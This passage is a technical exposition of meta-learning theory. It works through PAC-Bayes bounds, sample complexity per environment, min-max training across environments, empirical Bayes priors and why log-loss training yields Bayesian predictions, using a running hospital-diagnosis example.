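Baxter's learner picks one class and treats all the rules in it alike. A newer line of theory, called *PAC-Bayes*, lets the learner prefer some rules to others by degrees. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It starts from a bound for a single environment. Let π be a *prior*, a probability distribution over rules that the learner fixes before seeing the hospital's patients, and let ρ be a *posterior*, a distribution that it chooses afterwards. To classify a patient, the learner draws a rule from ρ. Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, use a version by David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m patients, every ρ satisfies

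error of ρ on new patients ≤ error of ρ on the m patients + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

KL(ρ‖π) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) over rules h drawn from ρ. It is zero if the learner keeps its prior and grows as the learner moves towards rules that were unlikely under the prior.

For example, suppose there are a million rules and the learner ends up certain of one of them. If the prior gave them all equal weight, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. If the prior gave that rule half of the weight, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.7. With 50 patients and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.46 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. A good prior therefore helps, but the bound requires one that doesn't depend on those 50 patients, so the learner has to get it from other data, such as data from other hospitals.

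Amit and Meir turn this into a theory of meta-learning, improving on a 2014 bound by Anastasia Pentina and Christoph Lampert. The learner starts with a distribution G₀ over priors and, after seeing the n training environments, replaces it with another, G. At a new hospital it draws a prior from G and adapts it to the local patients. The expected error there is at most the average training error plus two terms. One comes from having few examples in each environment. It is the average over the training environments of

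√[(KL(G‖G₀) + E[KL(ρᵢ‖π)] + ln(2nmᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1))],

where mᵢ is the number of examples in environment i, ρᵢ is the posterior there, and E averages over priors π drawn from G. The other comes from having few environments:

√[(KL(G‖G₀) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

The second formula doesn't contain the number of patients. Even if G equals G₀, so that the divergence is zero, the formula's value with δ = 0.05 is 0.58 for ten hospitals, 0.20 for a hundred and 0.07 for a thousand. With ten hospitals, the guarantee therefore allows an error of more than a half even if each hospital has a million records.

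The formulas also allow hospitals of different sizes, which Baxter's table did not. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) points out that when sizes differ, a learner can either count every environment equally or give more weight to those with more examples. The second goal suits a company that cares about how many patients it diagnoses correctly.

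PAC-Bayes is attractive partly because a learner can compute the bound from its training data and train by minimizing it, as Amit and Meir did with neural networks. But the bound's value can be useless even when the network works well. In *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability*, Farid and Majumdar (2021) calculated values for meta-learning bounds, which they noted earlier papers hadn't reported.

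They also proposed a bound that keeps a PAC-Bayes term for few environments but replaces the other term with one based on *uniform stability*, which measures how much the adapted rule's loss can change when one training example is replaced. A learner that takes only a few small steps from its starting point can't change much, so it is stable. This suits meta-learning well, since meta-learning aims to find a starting point from which a few steps are enough.

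In their simplest test, each environment was a circle within a disk, and the learner had to tell points inside the circle from points outside it after seeing ten examples. All methods first learned a prior from separate data. MR-MAML in the table is MAML with an extra penalty on complexity. Losses run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Bound on the loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amit and Meir | 1.05 | 0.165 |
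| MR-MAML | 0.34 | 0.158 |
| Farid and Majumdar | 0.22 | 0.166 |

A bound of 1.05 is *vacuous*, since no loss can exceed 1. The three methods performed almost equally well, so the table compares their guarantees rather than the learners themselves. On a harder problem, classifying sentences from Wikipedia articles into four classes with one example per class, Farid and Majumdar's bound was 0.50 and the measured loss was 0.39. Their bound was also vacuous on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. They attribute this partly to the larger network, whose many weights increase the divergence. PAC-Bayes bounds can also cover robot policies, which are discussed under reinforcement learning.

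### Too few patients to train a classifier

Baxter's argument requires enough patients in each hospital to tell how well a class fits there. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) shows that far fewer are enough in the *realisable case*, where some class in the family contains a perfect rule for each environment.

For example, suppose the right marker among the 100 blood markers is always higher in sick patients than in healthy patients of the same hospital. If we compare one sick and one healthy patient from each hospital, the right marker is higher in the sick patient every time, whereas a marker unrelated to the disease is higher in the sick patient about half the time. After 20 hospitals, the chance that any of 99 unrelated markers has also been higher in the sick patient every time is below 1 in 10,000, so forty patients are enough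 to identify the right marker. But two patients are nearly useless for finding a hospital's own cut-off, which could be anywhere between their two values.

In practice, other markers may be nearly as good as the right one, and the learner may have to construct a score instead of picking one from a list. In the longer version of the paper that Aliakbarpour and colleagues released in 2023, two examples per environment are still enough to learn a single score that combines p measurements, given on the order of p · ln(1/ε)/ε² environments.

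In the main result, the shared representation turns p measurements into k scores instead of one, each a different weighted sum of the measurements. Each environment has its own *half-space*, a rule that classifies patients as sick if their scores fall on one side of a flat boundary. When k is 2, the boundary is a straight line through a plot of the two scores. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that k + 2 examples per environment are enough to learn the representation and that k + 1 are not. Half-spaces over k scores have VC dimension k + 1, so the required number is the VC dimension plus one.

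For k = 2, a line can separate three patients in any way unless they lie on one line, so three patients per hospital give no evidence against any choice of scores. Four patients can give such evidence. For example, no line separates the sick from the healthy if the sick patients are at two opposite corners of a square and the healthy ones are at the other two. The learner looks for the representation that leaves the fewest hospitals where no line separates the two groups.

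If contradictions are rare, the learner needs a huge number of hospitals to find them. Suppose that with a bad choice of two scores, even the best line misdiagnoses 10% of a hospital's patients. A large sample from this hospital will almost certainly contain four patients who contradict the choice, but four patients drawn at random may not. If we ignore constants, the proof guarantees only that about 1 in 94,000 sets of four will contradict it. The number of environments in the theorem therefore grows exponentially with k.

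The table compares this result with two others from the same paper, for p = 1,000 measurements, k = 5 scores and ε = 0.1. It sets all constants and hidden logarithms to 1, so only the contrast between the rows is meaningful.

| Examples per environment | Environments | What the learner produces |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 86 trillion | a representation |
| 1,150 | 250 million | a representation |
| 1,150 | 1,000 | a procedure as complex as the whole training set |

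These are all upper bounds, and real problems may need much less. Still, seven patients per hospital are enough only in principle, and a company that can afford to record more at each hospital usually should.

The seven patients are too few to give the hospital that supplied them an accurate rule of its own, which takes at least on the order of k/ε examples. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that when there are at most k environments, learning them jointly through a shared representation takes as much data in the worst case as learning each one separately from all p measurements. Savings of the kind Baxter described start only when there are more than k environments.

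The lower limit of k + 2 examples applies when the data in each environment can have any distribution. With extra assumptions, even one example per environment may be informative. *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression* (2025) studies this case and calls it "meta-learning-without-learning", because one example is too few to learn any single environment. Its motivation is that it is often easier to obtain many environments with little data than a few with a lot. This is probably true of phone users but less so of hospitals, where signing a contract with each one may cost more than exporting its records.

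### The learning surface

In ordinary learning, a learning curve shows how error falls as the number of examples grows. *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) studies the *learning surface*, which gives the error for every combination of n environments and m examples in each. The learner returns any class in the family that can fit all the training data perfectly, and the error is measured for the worst such class and the worst Q. Error means the same as in Baxter's theorem. The paper assumes the realisable case and a finite family of classes, each with finite VC dimension.

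The height of the surface is then at most of order

1/n + (log m)/m.

The first term covers the risk that the training environments misrepresent Q, and the second covers the risk that the examples misrepresent their environments. In the proof, the first term is 2 · ln(N)/n for a family of N classes. For the 100 markers it falls to 0.1 with 92 hospitals, whereas Baxter's theorem required 248,000. Much of the difference comes from the realisable case, in which a single contradiction eliminates a class, whereas Baxter's theorem has to distinguish a bad class from one that did badly by chance.

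With n training hospitals, the error can't fall faster than 1/n, however many patients each hospital supplies. Suppose markers A and B both work perfectly in nine out of ten hospitals, and only one of them works in the rest. A company that samples ten hospitals has a 35% chance of missing the unusual kind (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It then can't tell from its data which marker is better, and if it picks the wrong one, its tool will fail at one hospital in ten. If the unusual kind makes up only 1% of hospitals, a company that samples 100 still has a 37% chance of missing it, but the wrong choice will fail at only one hospital in a hundred. Alon and colleagues prove that this limit holds for every method that has to return a class from the family, except when the family is trivial, such as when one example always reveals the right class.

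The number of examples behaves differently. As the number of environments grows without limit, one of two things happens, depending on the family:

- The error reaches zero with a fixed, finite number of examples per environment.
- The error reaches zero only if the number of examples also grows without limit, and it falls no faster than about 1/m. (Strictly, the lemma behind this establishes the limit for infinitely many values of m, not for each one.)

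Which of the two applies depends on the *dual Helly number*. If no rule in a class fits some set of examples, one can ask how few of those examples already show it. The dual Helly number is the smallest number that is always enough. For cut-offs on one marker it is 2, because whenever no cut-off fits, there is a healthy patient whose value is at least as high as a sick patient's. For straight lines in a plane it is 4. If the number is finite for every class in the family, the largest of them is a sufficient number of examples per environment. (Alon and colleagues use a refined version that ignores sets of examples that no class in the family could fit, and this makes the condition necessary as well as sufficient.)

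A class with a low VC dimension can have a high dual Helly number. Suppose a hospital has 500 wards, and a class contains the 500 rules that each declare exactly one ward contaminated. The class has VC dimension 1. If all the wards are clean, every rule is wrong, but an inspector would have to check all 500 wards to prove it, because the last one could still be contaminated. If patients are spread evenly over the wards, each rule is wrong for only 1 patient in 500. Alon and colleagues generalise the dual Helly number to allow for such small errors. For any tolerated error, their version gives the exact number of examples per environment that the learner needs as the number of environments goes to infinity.

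Their main example is a family of half-spaces in a very high-dimensional space, where each class allows only directions from a d-dimensional selection. With 1,000 blood markers, for example, each class could use weighted sums of a different set of five. Then d is 5, and d + 2 = 7 patients per hospital are enough to find the right set as the number of hospitals goes to infinity. As in Aliakbarpour and colleagues' result, this is far too little data to train a useful rule for any one hospital, even if the learner already knows which five markers matter.

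Realisability is a strong assumption because diagnoses are sometimes wrong, and one misdiagnosed patient can eliminate the right marker. Alon and colleagues leave the case where no class is perfect to future work. Aliakbarpour and colleagues cover it, but only when each hospital has enough patients to measure how well a class fits, as in the lower two rows of their table.

The restriction to finite families still allows neural networks, since a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with W 32-bit weights has at most 2^(32W) settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22W, so the bound again requires a number of environments proportional to the number of weights, as Baxter's bound did.

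The restriction matters a lot in pure mathematics. Alon and colleagues describe an infinite family of classes, each with VC dimension 1. Each class corresponds to a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule in the class picks out one number from that set. They show that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle whether a learner can learn this family. The question is connected to the continuum hypothesis, which those axioms neither prove nor refute. So no simple measure like the VC dimension can separate learnable families from unlearnable ones in general.

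### What data from the new environment are worth

Baxter's error and the learning surface both assume that the learner will find the best rule in its class once it reaches the new hospital. This takes many more examples from the new hospital than the learner needs from each training hospital. For half-spaces over k scores, Aliakbarpour and colleagues put the number at about k/ε². With k = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 500 patients, again ignoring constants, compared with seven from each training hospital.

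*Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) examines how far data from old environments can replace data from a new one. It gives lower bounds on worst-case error that hold for every algorithm. The learner trains on data from clearly different environments, J in total counting the new one, and has to estimate the new environment's parameters. In one of the bounds, an example from a training environment counts for only 1/(J − 1) as much as an example from the new environment. With 1,024 kinds of hospital, for instance, data from one patient at the new hospital would count as much as data from 1,023 patients at the others.

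Another bound applies when the training environments leave part of the range unseen. Suppose the company has data from 10 of the 1,024 kinds of hospital, and each patient from the new hospital provides at most 0.1 bits of information about which kind the hospital is. Without local patients, the worst-case loss is at least 90% of a fixed amount that depends on how different the hospitals are. With 50 local patients, this lower bound drops to 40%. More records from the ten training hospitals don't lower it.

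This result is more pessimistic than the 1/n of the learning surface, partly because Lucas and colleagues consider the worst hospital instead of an average one. They also assume little about how hospitals resemble each other, which they acknowledge may make their bounds too pessimistic. For example, if one marker works in every hospital, ten hospitals may reveal it, leaving the tool little to learn at the eleventh.

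Papers from 2026 connect the two stages more closely. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) analyses a learner that estimates how complex each training environment is under a given representation, and picks the representation that makes the most complex environment as simple as possible. In *Learning to Infer* (2026), a model trains on many estimation problems to solve new ones. If each problem has s observations and the probability densities are very smooth, s times a power of log s training problems are enough. Under this bound, a model that will see more data in each new environment also needs more training environments, because more data allow a more accurate answer and the model must be trained well enough to reach that accuracy.

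## How many environments it takes when the learner cannot adapt

A company that ships one fixed rule cannot use data from local patients to correct it at the eleventh hospital. The number of training hospitals it needs depends on its goal. Ordinary learning theory gives most of the answer if the company wants a low average error. Keeping the error tolerable in almost every hospital requires a different training method and a different measure of complexity.

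### Low average error

Learning to do well on average across hospitals is ordinary learning on the mixture of all hospitals' patients. Garg and colleagues showed this by taking one patient from each hospital. A learner that uses all its records can't treat them as independent draws from this mixture, because they come in batches from the same few hospitals.

Consider a rule that makes no errors in half of all hospitals and has an error of 0.5 in the rest, so that it averages 0.25. An estimate of this average from ten hospitals has a standard deviation of about 0.08, even with unlimited patients in each, because it depends on how many of the ten are in the bad half. A bound by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, has the same feature. For typical hypothesis classes, pooled training on n environments with m examples each gives an average error that exceeds the best in the class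 by at most the order of

1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

With ten hospitals and 10,000 patients in each, the first term is 0.003 and the second is 0.32. More patients reduce only the first.

### What the learner gains from knowing which records belong together

Garg and colleagues describe three problems in which learning is much easier when records are grouped by hospital, though each requires strong assumptions.

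In one of them, the same true rule holds everywhere, but each hospital records wrong diagnoses at its own fixed rate, always below a half. In the pooled records the error rate seems to vary from patient to patient, and Garg and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for that kind of noise, even for simple classes. Within a single hospital the rate is constant, which is much easier to handle. The learner therefore trains a separate classifier in each hospital and uses it to relabel one patient it had set aside. This produces n patients, one per hospital, whose labels are almost certainly right, and an ordinary learner can learn the rule from them. This approach saves computing time, but the number of hospitals still has to grow as the tolerated error shrinks.

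Another problem is learning a decision tree, which diagnoses a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a "leaf" holding the diagnosis. For a tree with s leaves and p possible questions, the fastest algorithm that Garg and colleagues knew of takes time p^O(log s), which quickly becomes impractical. They get a fast algorithm by assuming that all patients of any one hospital end up in the same leaf. For each hospital whose patients are sick, the learner lists the answers they all share. It calls a new patient sick if they match every answer on one of these lists. The expected error is below s/n + 2p/m, which is 0.03 with 20 leaves, 50 questions, 1,000 hospitals and 10,000 patients in each. Few real environments satisfy the same-leaf assumption, since every hospital would have to treat either only sick patients or only healthy ones.

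The third result is the most relevant to the company because it reduces the number of hospitals needed. The learner computes how strongly each feature correlates with the diagnosis in each hospital, and keeps only the features whose correlation reaches a threshold β in every hospital. Garg and colleagues assume that the reliable features determine the diagnosis without error, have the same distribution everywhere, and have correlations clearly above β. They also assume that every other feature's correlation is clearly below β in more than a tenth of hospitals, so an unreliable feature is kept after n hospitals with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. If the learner could measure correlations exactly, 89 hospitals would be enough to eliminate every unreliable feature from a set of 547 with 95% confidence, and 160 would be enough for a set of a million. Making the final rule more accurate requires more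 patients but not more hospitals.

Garg and colleagues tried a variant of this on university web pages. The learner had to tell faculty pages from student pages using 547 words, with 711 training pages from four universities and 2,054 test pages from 100 others. The variant penalised words whose correlation with the page type differed between universities, and it generally beat a baseline that chose words by overall correlation. For example, it penalised "19", which had predicted student pages only because those pages were downloaded at 7 p.m. at some universities and the files included the time. The experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem, because four universities are far fewer than 89 and the data broke one of the theorem's assumptions. Those assumptions imply that faculty pages make up the same share everywhere, but they were 20% to 24% of the training pages and 47%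 of the test pages.

### Where pooled training goes wrong

For the most-environments goal, pooled training can select the wrong rule however much data it has. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two rules. The steady rule has an error of 0.3 in every hospital. The erratic rule, from the start of this section, has no errors in half of the hospitals and an error of 0.5 in the others. Pooled training selects the erratic rule because its average error is only 0.25. But with an error threshold of 0.3, the erratic rule fails in half of the hospitals and the steady rule fails in none.

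Collecting data from more hospitals makes this worse. Suppose every hospital has enough patients for the company to know both errors there exactly. With ten training hospitals, pooled training picks the erratic rule if at most five of them are in its bad half, which has a probability of 62%. With a hundred hospitals, the probability that it picks the erratic rule is 97%.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic that one strategy can serve both goals. They convert a bound A on the average error into a bound, A + √(A(1 − κ)/κ), that holds in at least a fraction 1 − κ of environments. Because the converted bound rises with A, they suggest that a strategy that works well for the average should also work well for the worst case. But it follows only that the same choices minimise both *bounds*, and in Dwork and colleagues' example the rule with the lower average has the higher worst-case error. Markov's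 inequality also gives a tighter bound whenever the converted bound is below 1. With A = 0.03 and κ = 0.1, it gives 0.3, whereas the converted bound is 0.55.

An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound. In at least 90% of environments, a rule's error is at most its average error plus three standard deviations of the error across environments. A rule with an average error of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.03 thus has an error of at most 0.29 in at least 90% of hospitals. But the company would need to know the standard deviation, which it can estimate only roughly from ten hospitals.

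### The domain shattering dimension

To find out how many environments a learner needs, Dwork and colleagues measure how freely a class can succeed in some environments while failing in others, much as the VC dimension measures how freely a class can label points.

The definition uses an error threshold τ and a margin α. A hypothesis succeeds in an environment if its error is below τ − α, fails if its error is above τ, and otherwise does neither. A class *shatters* a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups (one of which may be empty), some hypothesis in the class succeeds throughout the first group and fails throughout the second. The *domain shattering dimension* is the size of the largest set of environments that the class shatters.

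For example, if τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, success means an error below 0.2. Suppose there are two hospitals and four rules.

| Rule | Error in hospital A | Error in hospital B | Succeeds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | both |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | A only |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | B only |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | neither |

The four rules cover all four possibilities, so they shatter the pair and the dimension is 2. A company that knows only that a rule succeeds in A can't tell whether it will succeed in B. If rule 2 had an error of 0.25 in B instead of 0.4, it would neither succeed nor fail there. No rule would then succeed in A and fail in B, so the dimension would drop to 1.

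Shattering k environments takes at least 2ᵏ rules, so a class of a million rules has a dimension of at most 19. If no rule ever exceeds the threshold, the dimension is zero and the company needs no training hospitals. An older measure, the *fat-shattering dimension*, can still be large in that case because it allows a different threshold for each environment. Dwork and colleagues use a single fixed threshold to avoid this.

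### Min-max training

Dwork and colleagues replace pooled training with *min-max training*. The learner estimates every rule's error separately in each training hospital and picks the rule whose highest error is lowest. In the example with two rules, it picks the steady one unless all the training hospitals are in the half where the erratic rule is perfect, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening with ten hospitals.

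The guarantee assumes that the class contains a rule whose error is somewhat below the target in every environment. Suppose the company wants an error of at most τ = 0.3 at new hospitals, with a margin of α = 0.1, and has enough patients to estimate every error to within ε = 0.02. The guarantee then requires a rule with an error of at most τ − α − 2ε = 0.16 in every hospital. That rule's estimated error is below 0.18 everywhere, so the worst estimate for the rule the learner picks is also below 0.18. The chosen rule's true error is therefore below 0.2 in every training hospital.

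The proof must then extend this to new hospitals. It treats each hospital as a data point and each rule as a labelling of hospitals, with 0 for success, 1 for failure and a blank for anything in between. Noga Alon, Steve Hanneke, Ron Holzman and Shay Moran developed a theory of such partial labellings, and *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) takes it further. The VC dimension of these labellings is the domain shattering dimension, d. The chosen rule labels all n training hospitals 0, and the question is how likely it is that some rule does this but would label more than a share γ of all hospitals 1.

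1. Imagine a second sample of n hospitals. A rule that fails in more than a share γ of all hospitals will, with probability at least 1/2, fail in more than γn/2 of these. So it is enough to show that probably no rule has a perfect record in the first sample and that many failures in the second.
2. Put the 2n hospitals together and split them into two samples at random. If a rule fails in more than γn/2 of them, the chance that all the failures land in the second sample is at most (1 − γ/4)ⁿ.
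3. Count the labellings. There may be infinitely many rules, but on 2n hospitals one can fill in the blanks so that only about (2n)^O(d log 2n) different labellings remain.
4. Multiply this count by the probability in step 2, and choose γ large enough to make the product small.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule exceeds the threshold in at most a share

O((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n)

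of all hospitals. One of the two logarithms comes from the blanks. With complete labellings, the exponent in step 3 would be d instead of d log 2n.

### How far the bound can improve

A matching lower bound can't hold for every family of environments. Suppose each hospital treats a kind of patient that no other hospital sees. A learner that knew all the possible hospitals could combine the best rule for each into one predictor without any training data, even if the dimension were large.

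Dwork and colleagues therefore add a few environments to the family. One is an easy hospital where every rule in the class is always right. They also take d hospitals that the class shatters and add a mirror image of each, which mixes patients from the easy hospital with patients from the original hospital, the latter with their diagnoses reversed. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, two sevenths of the mirror hospital's patients have reversed diagnoses, and no predictor can have error below 0.22 in both a hospital and its mirror image. These additions don't change the dimension.

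Suppose a coin toss decides, for each of the d hospitals, whether the original or the mirror image exists, and suppose Q gives most of its weight to the easy hospital. If a learner hasn't sampled a particular one of the d hospitals, it can only guess which version exists, and it will be wrong about half the time. No algorithm can guarantee a share of failures below order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

The table compares the two bounds for d = 5 and δ = 0.05, with all constants set to 1.

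| Training environments, n | Upper bound on share of failures | Lower bound on share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of log² n, so theorists call them nearly matching, but at 1,000 hospitals the difference is thirtyfold. The lower bound also applies to a stricter threshold than the upper bound, which in the example is below 0.22 instead of 0.3.

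### The link to VC dimension

Nobody can compute the domain shattering dimension directly without knowing which environments are possible. Dwork and colleagues show, however, that it is at most of order

VC dimension × log(1/α)

for any family of environments. So any class that is learnable from examples in a single environment is also learnable from sampled environments, provided that it contains a rule that works in all of them.

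The factor log(1/α) is sometimes unavoidable. Cut-offs on one blood marker have VC dimension 1, but Dwork and colleagues construct hospitals where sick and healthy patients alternate along the marker's scale. Small shifts of the cut-off then move the error just above or just below 0.3. With α = 0.01, cut-offs shatter at least four such hospitals, and with α = 0.001, at least seven. A company that wants near-optimal performance in new hospitals may therefore need more training hospitals than one that accepts a wide margin.

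The dimension can also be far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose every hospital belongs to one of four types, and any rule that meets the threshold in one hospital has nearly the same error in the others of its type. A class can't shatter two hospitals of the same type, because a rule that succeeds in one can't fail in the other. The dimension is then at most four, even for a huge neural network. Counting the possible settings of a network with a million 32-bit weights, as in the previous section, bounds the dimension only by 32 million.

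The company can run min-max training without knowing the types or how many there are, because the training doesn't use d, τ or α. But the company needs to know d, or a bound on it, to say how reliable the resulting rule is.

### Is any rule acceptable everywhere?

One rule could plausibly be acceptable everywhere if the disease has the same signs in all patients and hospitals record those signs in the same way. Dwork and colleagues compare this to how someone who learned to drive in one country can drive reasonably well in another. This is much less plausible if hospitals calibrate their machines differently, as in the previous section. Suppose the right cut-off for a blood marker is 5 at one hospital and 9 at another, and at both hospitals 40% of patients have values between the two, distributed in the same way. These patients are sick at the first hospital and healthy at the second. Any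 fixed rule that sees only the marker must then misdiagnose at least 20% of patients at one of the hospitals, whereas a tool that adapts could do well at both.

A richer class may solve this problem, for example if it includes rules that also use the machine's model number. But it can also have a higher dimension and so need more training hospitals. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to choose a class that is rich enough without being too complex.

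Training data can refute the assumption that some rule in the class is acceptable everywhere. If the best rule for one training hospital still has an error of 0.4 there, no rule in the class can meet a threshold of 0.3 in every hospital. Data from ten hospitals can't confirm the assumption, because a hospital that the company didn't sample may be an exception. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that nobody can verify conditions that are sufficient for generalisation with a limited number of training environments.

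The company doesn't have to confirm this assumption. The four-step argument above gives the same guarantee for *any* rule that succeeds in all the training hospitals, whether or not a rule exists that works everywhere. The assumption only ensures in advance that min-max training will find a rule that succeeds in all the training hospitals.

The problem is harder when every rule fails somewhere. Suppose 2% of hospitals have a software fault that reverses all their recorded diagnoses. One rule has an error of 0.1 in normal hospitals and 0.9 in faulty ones. Another, barely better than guessing, has errors of 0.45 and 0.55. Min-max training picks the second rule if the training set includes even one faulty hospital. The chance of including one is 18% with ten training hospitals and 87% with a hundred, so here too the outcome gets worse as the sample grows. Pooled training would very probably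 pick the first rule, which is clearly the better choice for a company that can accept failure in 2% of hospitals.

The company could instead look for a rule that meets the threshold in all but a small share γ of its training hospitals. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, a paper mainly about environments chosen by an adversary that also derives a saving in labelled data, prove that such a rule will exceed a slightly higher threshold in at most a share

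γ + C(√(γa) + a)

of new hospitals. Here C is a constant and a is essentially the earlier bound, (d log² n + log(1/δ))/n. With γ = 0.05, a = 0.01 and C set to 1, the share is about 8%. The price of tolerating some failures in training is that the guarantee never falls below γ, however many hospitals the company samples.

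## How meta-learning turns sampled tasks into a prior

A tool that can adapt has to weigh data from a few patients at the new hospital against what it learned from the old ones. Bayesian statistics gives an exact way to do this, given a *prior*, a probability distribution over what the new hospital might be like. If hospitals are independent draws from Q, the best prior is Q, which nobody can write down. Meta-learning either estimates Q from the training environments or trains a network to behave as if it had Q as its prior.

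### Estimating a prior from other hospitals

The statistician Herbert Robbins introduced the basic method, *empirical Bayes*, in 1956. Suppose the company wants to know how long the average patient stays at each hospital. It records 25 patients per hospital, and individual stays have a standard deviation of 5 days. Sampling noise therefore gives each hospital's observed mean a variance of 1 around its true mean. Across hospitals, the observed means average 10 days and have a variance of 5. Noise accounts for 1 of the 5, so the true means have a variance of about 4.

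At a new hospital, the 25 patients stay for 15 days on average. The true mean is probably lower, because unusually high observations tend to come from hospitals where the noise happened to be positive. If the true means follow a normal distribution, the best estimate goes 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the way from the overall average to the observation:

10 + 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 14.

Across hospitals, this estimate has an expected squared error of 0.8, compared with 1 for the observed mean. The other hospitals' data determine how much weight to give the local data. If the observed means had a variance of only 1, noise would explain all of it, and the best estimate for the new hospital would be 10.

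With few hospitals, the estimated prior is rough. A sample of ten hospitals could easily give an observed variance of 2.6 or 7.4 instead of 5, and the estimate would then be 13.1 or 14.3. With a thousand hospitals, the estimate would usually be within 0.1 of 14.

The estimate also depends on assuming a normal distribution. Suppose half of all hospitals have a true mean of 8 days and the rest have a true mean of 12. The true means still average 10 and have a variance of 4, but a hospital with an observed mean of 15 is almost certainly one of the 12-day hospitals, so the best estimate is 12, not 14.

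For some kinds of data, Robbins could avoid assuming any shape for the prior. Suppose each hospital counts its infections in a month, and infections occur independently at a rate that differs between hospitals. If 200 hospitals report two infections and 120 report three, the best estimate of the monthly rate at a hospital that reported two is 3 × 120/200 = 1.8. In general, the estimate for a hospital with k infections is (k + 1) times the number of hospitals with k + 1 infections, divided by the number with k. The prior doesn't appear in this formula because the counts already reflect it.

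### The objective prior

Baxter (1997), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling*, brought a similar idea to machine learning. He called Q an *objective prior*, meaning that it describes a random process in the world from which a learner can sample, whereas a subjective prior expresses someone's beliefs.

Baxter's learner doesn't know Q, but it has a set of candidate priors and a *hyper-prior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate. The learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule using data from the training environments, then uses the updated mixture of candidates as its prior in the next environment. In the length-of-stay example, the candidates could be the set of all normal distributions, and data from many hospitals would shift probability towards those with a mean near 10 and a variance near 4.

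This Bayesian version answers a question that the bounds for shared features left open. Those bounds put the number of examples needed per environment at no more than the order of a + b/n, where a counts the numbers that are specific to each environment and b counts the numbers that all n environments share. An upper bound that falls as n grows doesn't prove that learning several environments together helps, since learning them separately might need fewer examples than its own bound suggests. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview that he wrote in the 1990s, gives a result without this gap. It measures how much extra information the learner needs to encode each new example, compared with someone who knows the environment's true distribution. Summed over m examples in each of n environments, the average cost per environment is

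(a + b/n) · (log m)/2,

plus terms that grow more slowly with m. A learner that knows Q pays a · (log m)/2. With a = 10 and b = 10,000, not knowing Q doubles the cost for a learner with 1,000 environments and adds 1% for one with 100,000.

The result assumes that Q is one of the candidates, so it wouldn't apply if there were two kinds of hospital and all the candidates were normal distributions. A richer set of candidates is more likely to include Q, but it usually makes the Bayesian calculation impractical. A network with memory can learn to approximate the answer without doing the calculation.

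### Why log loss produces Bayesian predictions

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how this works. The network reads a sequence of observations from one environment and predicts each observation before seeing it. Its memory is a list of numbers that it updates after every observation. Its weights, which determine how it updates the memory and makes predictions, stay fixed within an environment. Training repeats four steps:

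1. Draw an environment at random and reset the memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Let the network assign a probability to each possible next observation, then reveal what comes next. The *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual observation.
3. Let the network update its memory, and continue to the end of the sequence.
4. After a batch of environments, adjust the weights to reduce the total loss.

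Let θ stand for an environment and P(θ) for its probability under Q. Let τ be a whole sequence of observations, and π(τ) the probability that the network gives to it, which is the product of its successive predictions. The expected total loss is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) · (−log π(τ)) = −Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ),

where P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ) is the probability of seeing τ in a randomly drawn environment. The right-hand side no longer mentions individual environments, because the loss depends only on the sequence. It equals the entropy of P, which the network can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖π), which is zero only if π equals P. The best possible network therefore gives every sequence its true probability, and its prediction for the next observation is

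P(xₜ | earlier data) = Σ_θ P(θ | earlier data) · P(xₜ | θ, earlier data).

This is the Bayesian prediction with Q as the prior. It averages the predictions for all possible environments, weighting each environment by its probability given the data so far.

The two urns from the exchangeability example, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, illustrate this. After one red ball, the probability that the next is red is 0.82. Predicting 0.82 gives an average log loss of 0.47 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.50 for predicting 0.9 and 0.69 for predicting 0.5. After two red balls, the best prediction is 0.89. A network can learn these values without being told that there are two kinds of urn.

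To make such predictions, the memory must keep everything in the past observations that helps predict the next one. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, and the Bayesian probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. When they plotted its memory states, they found a grid much like one of head and tail counts.

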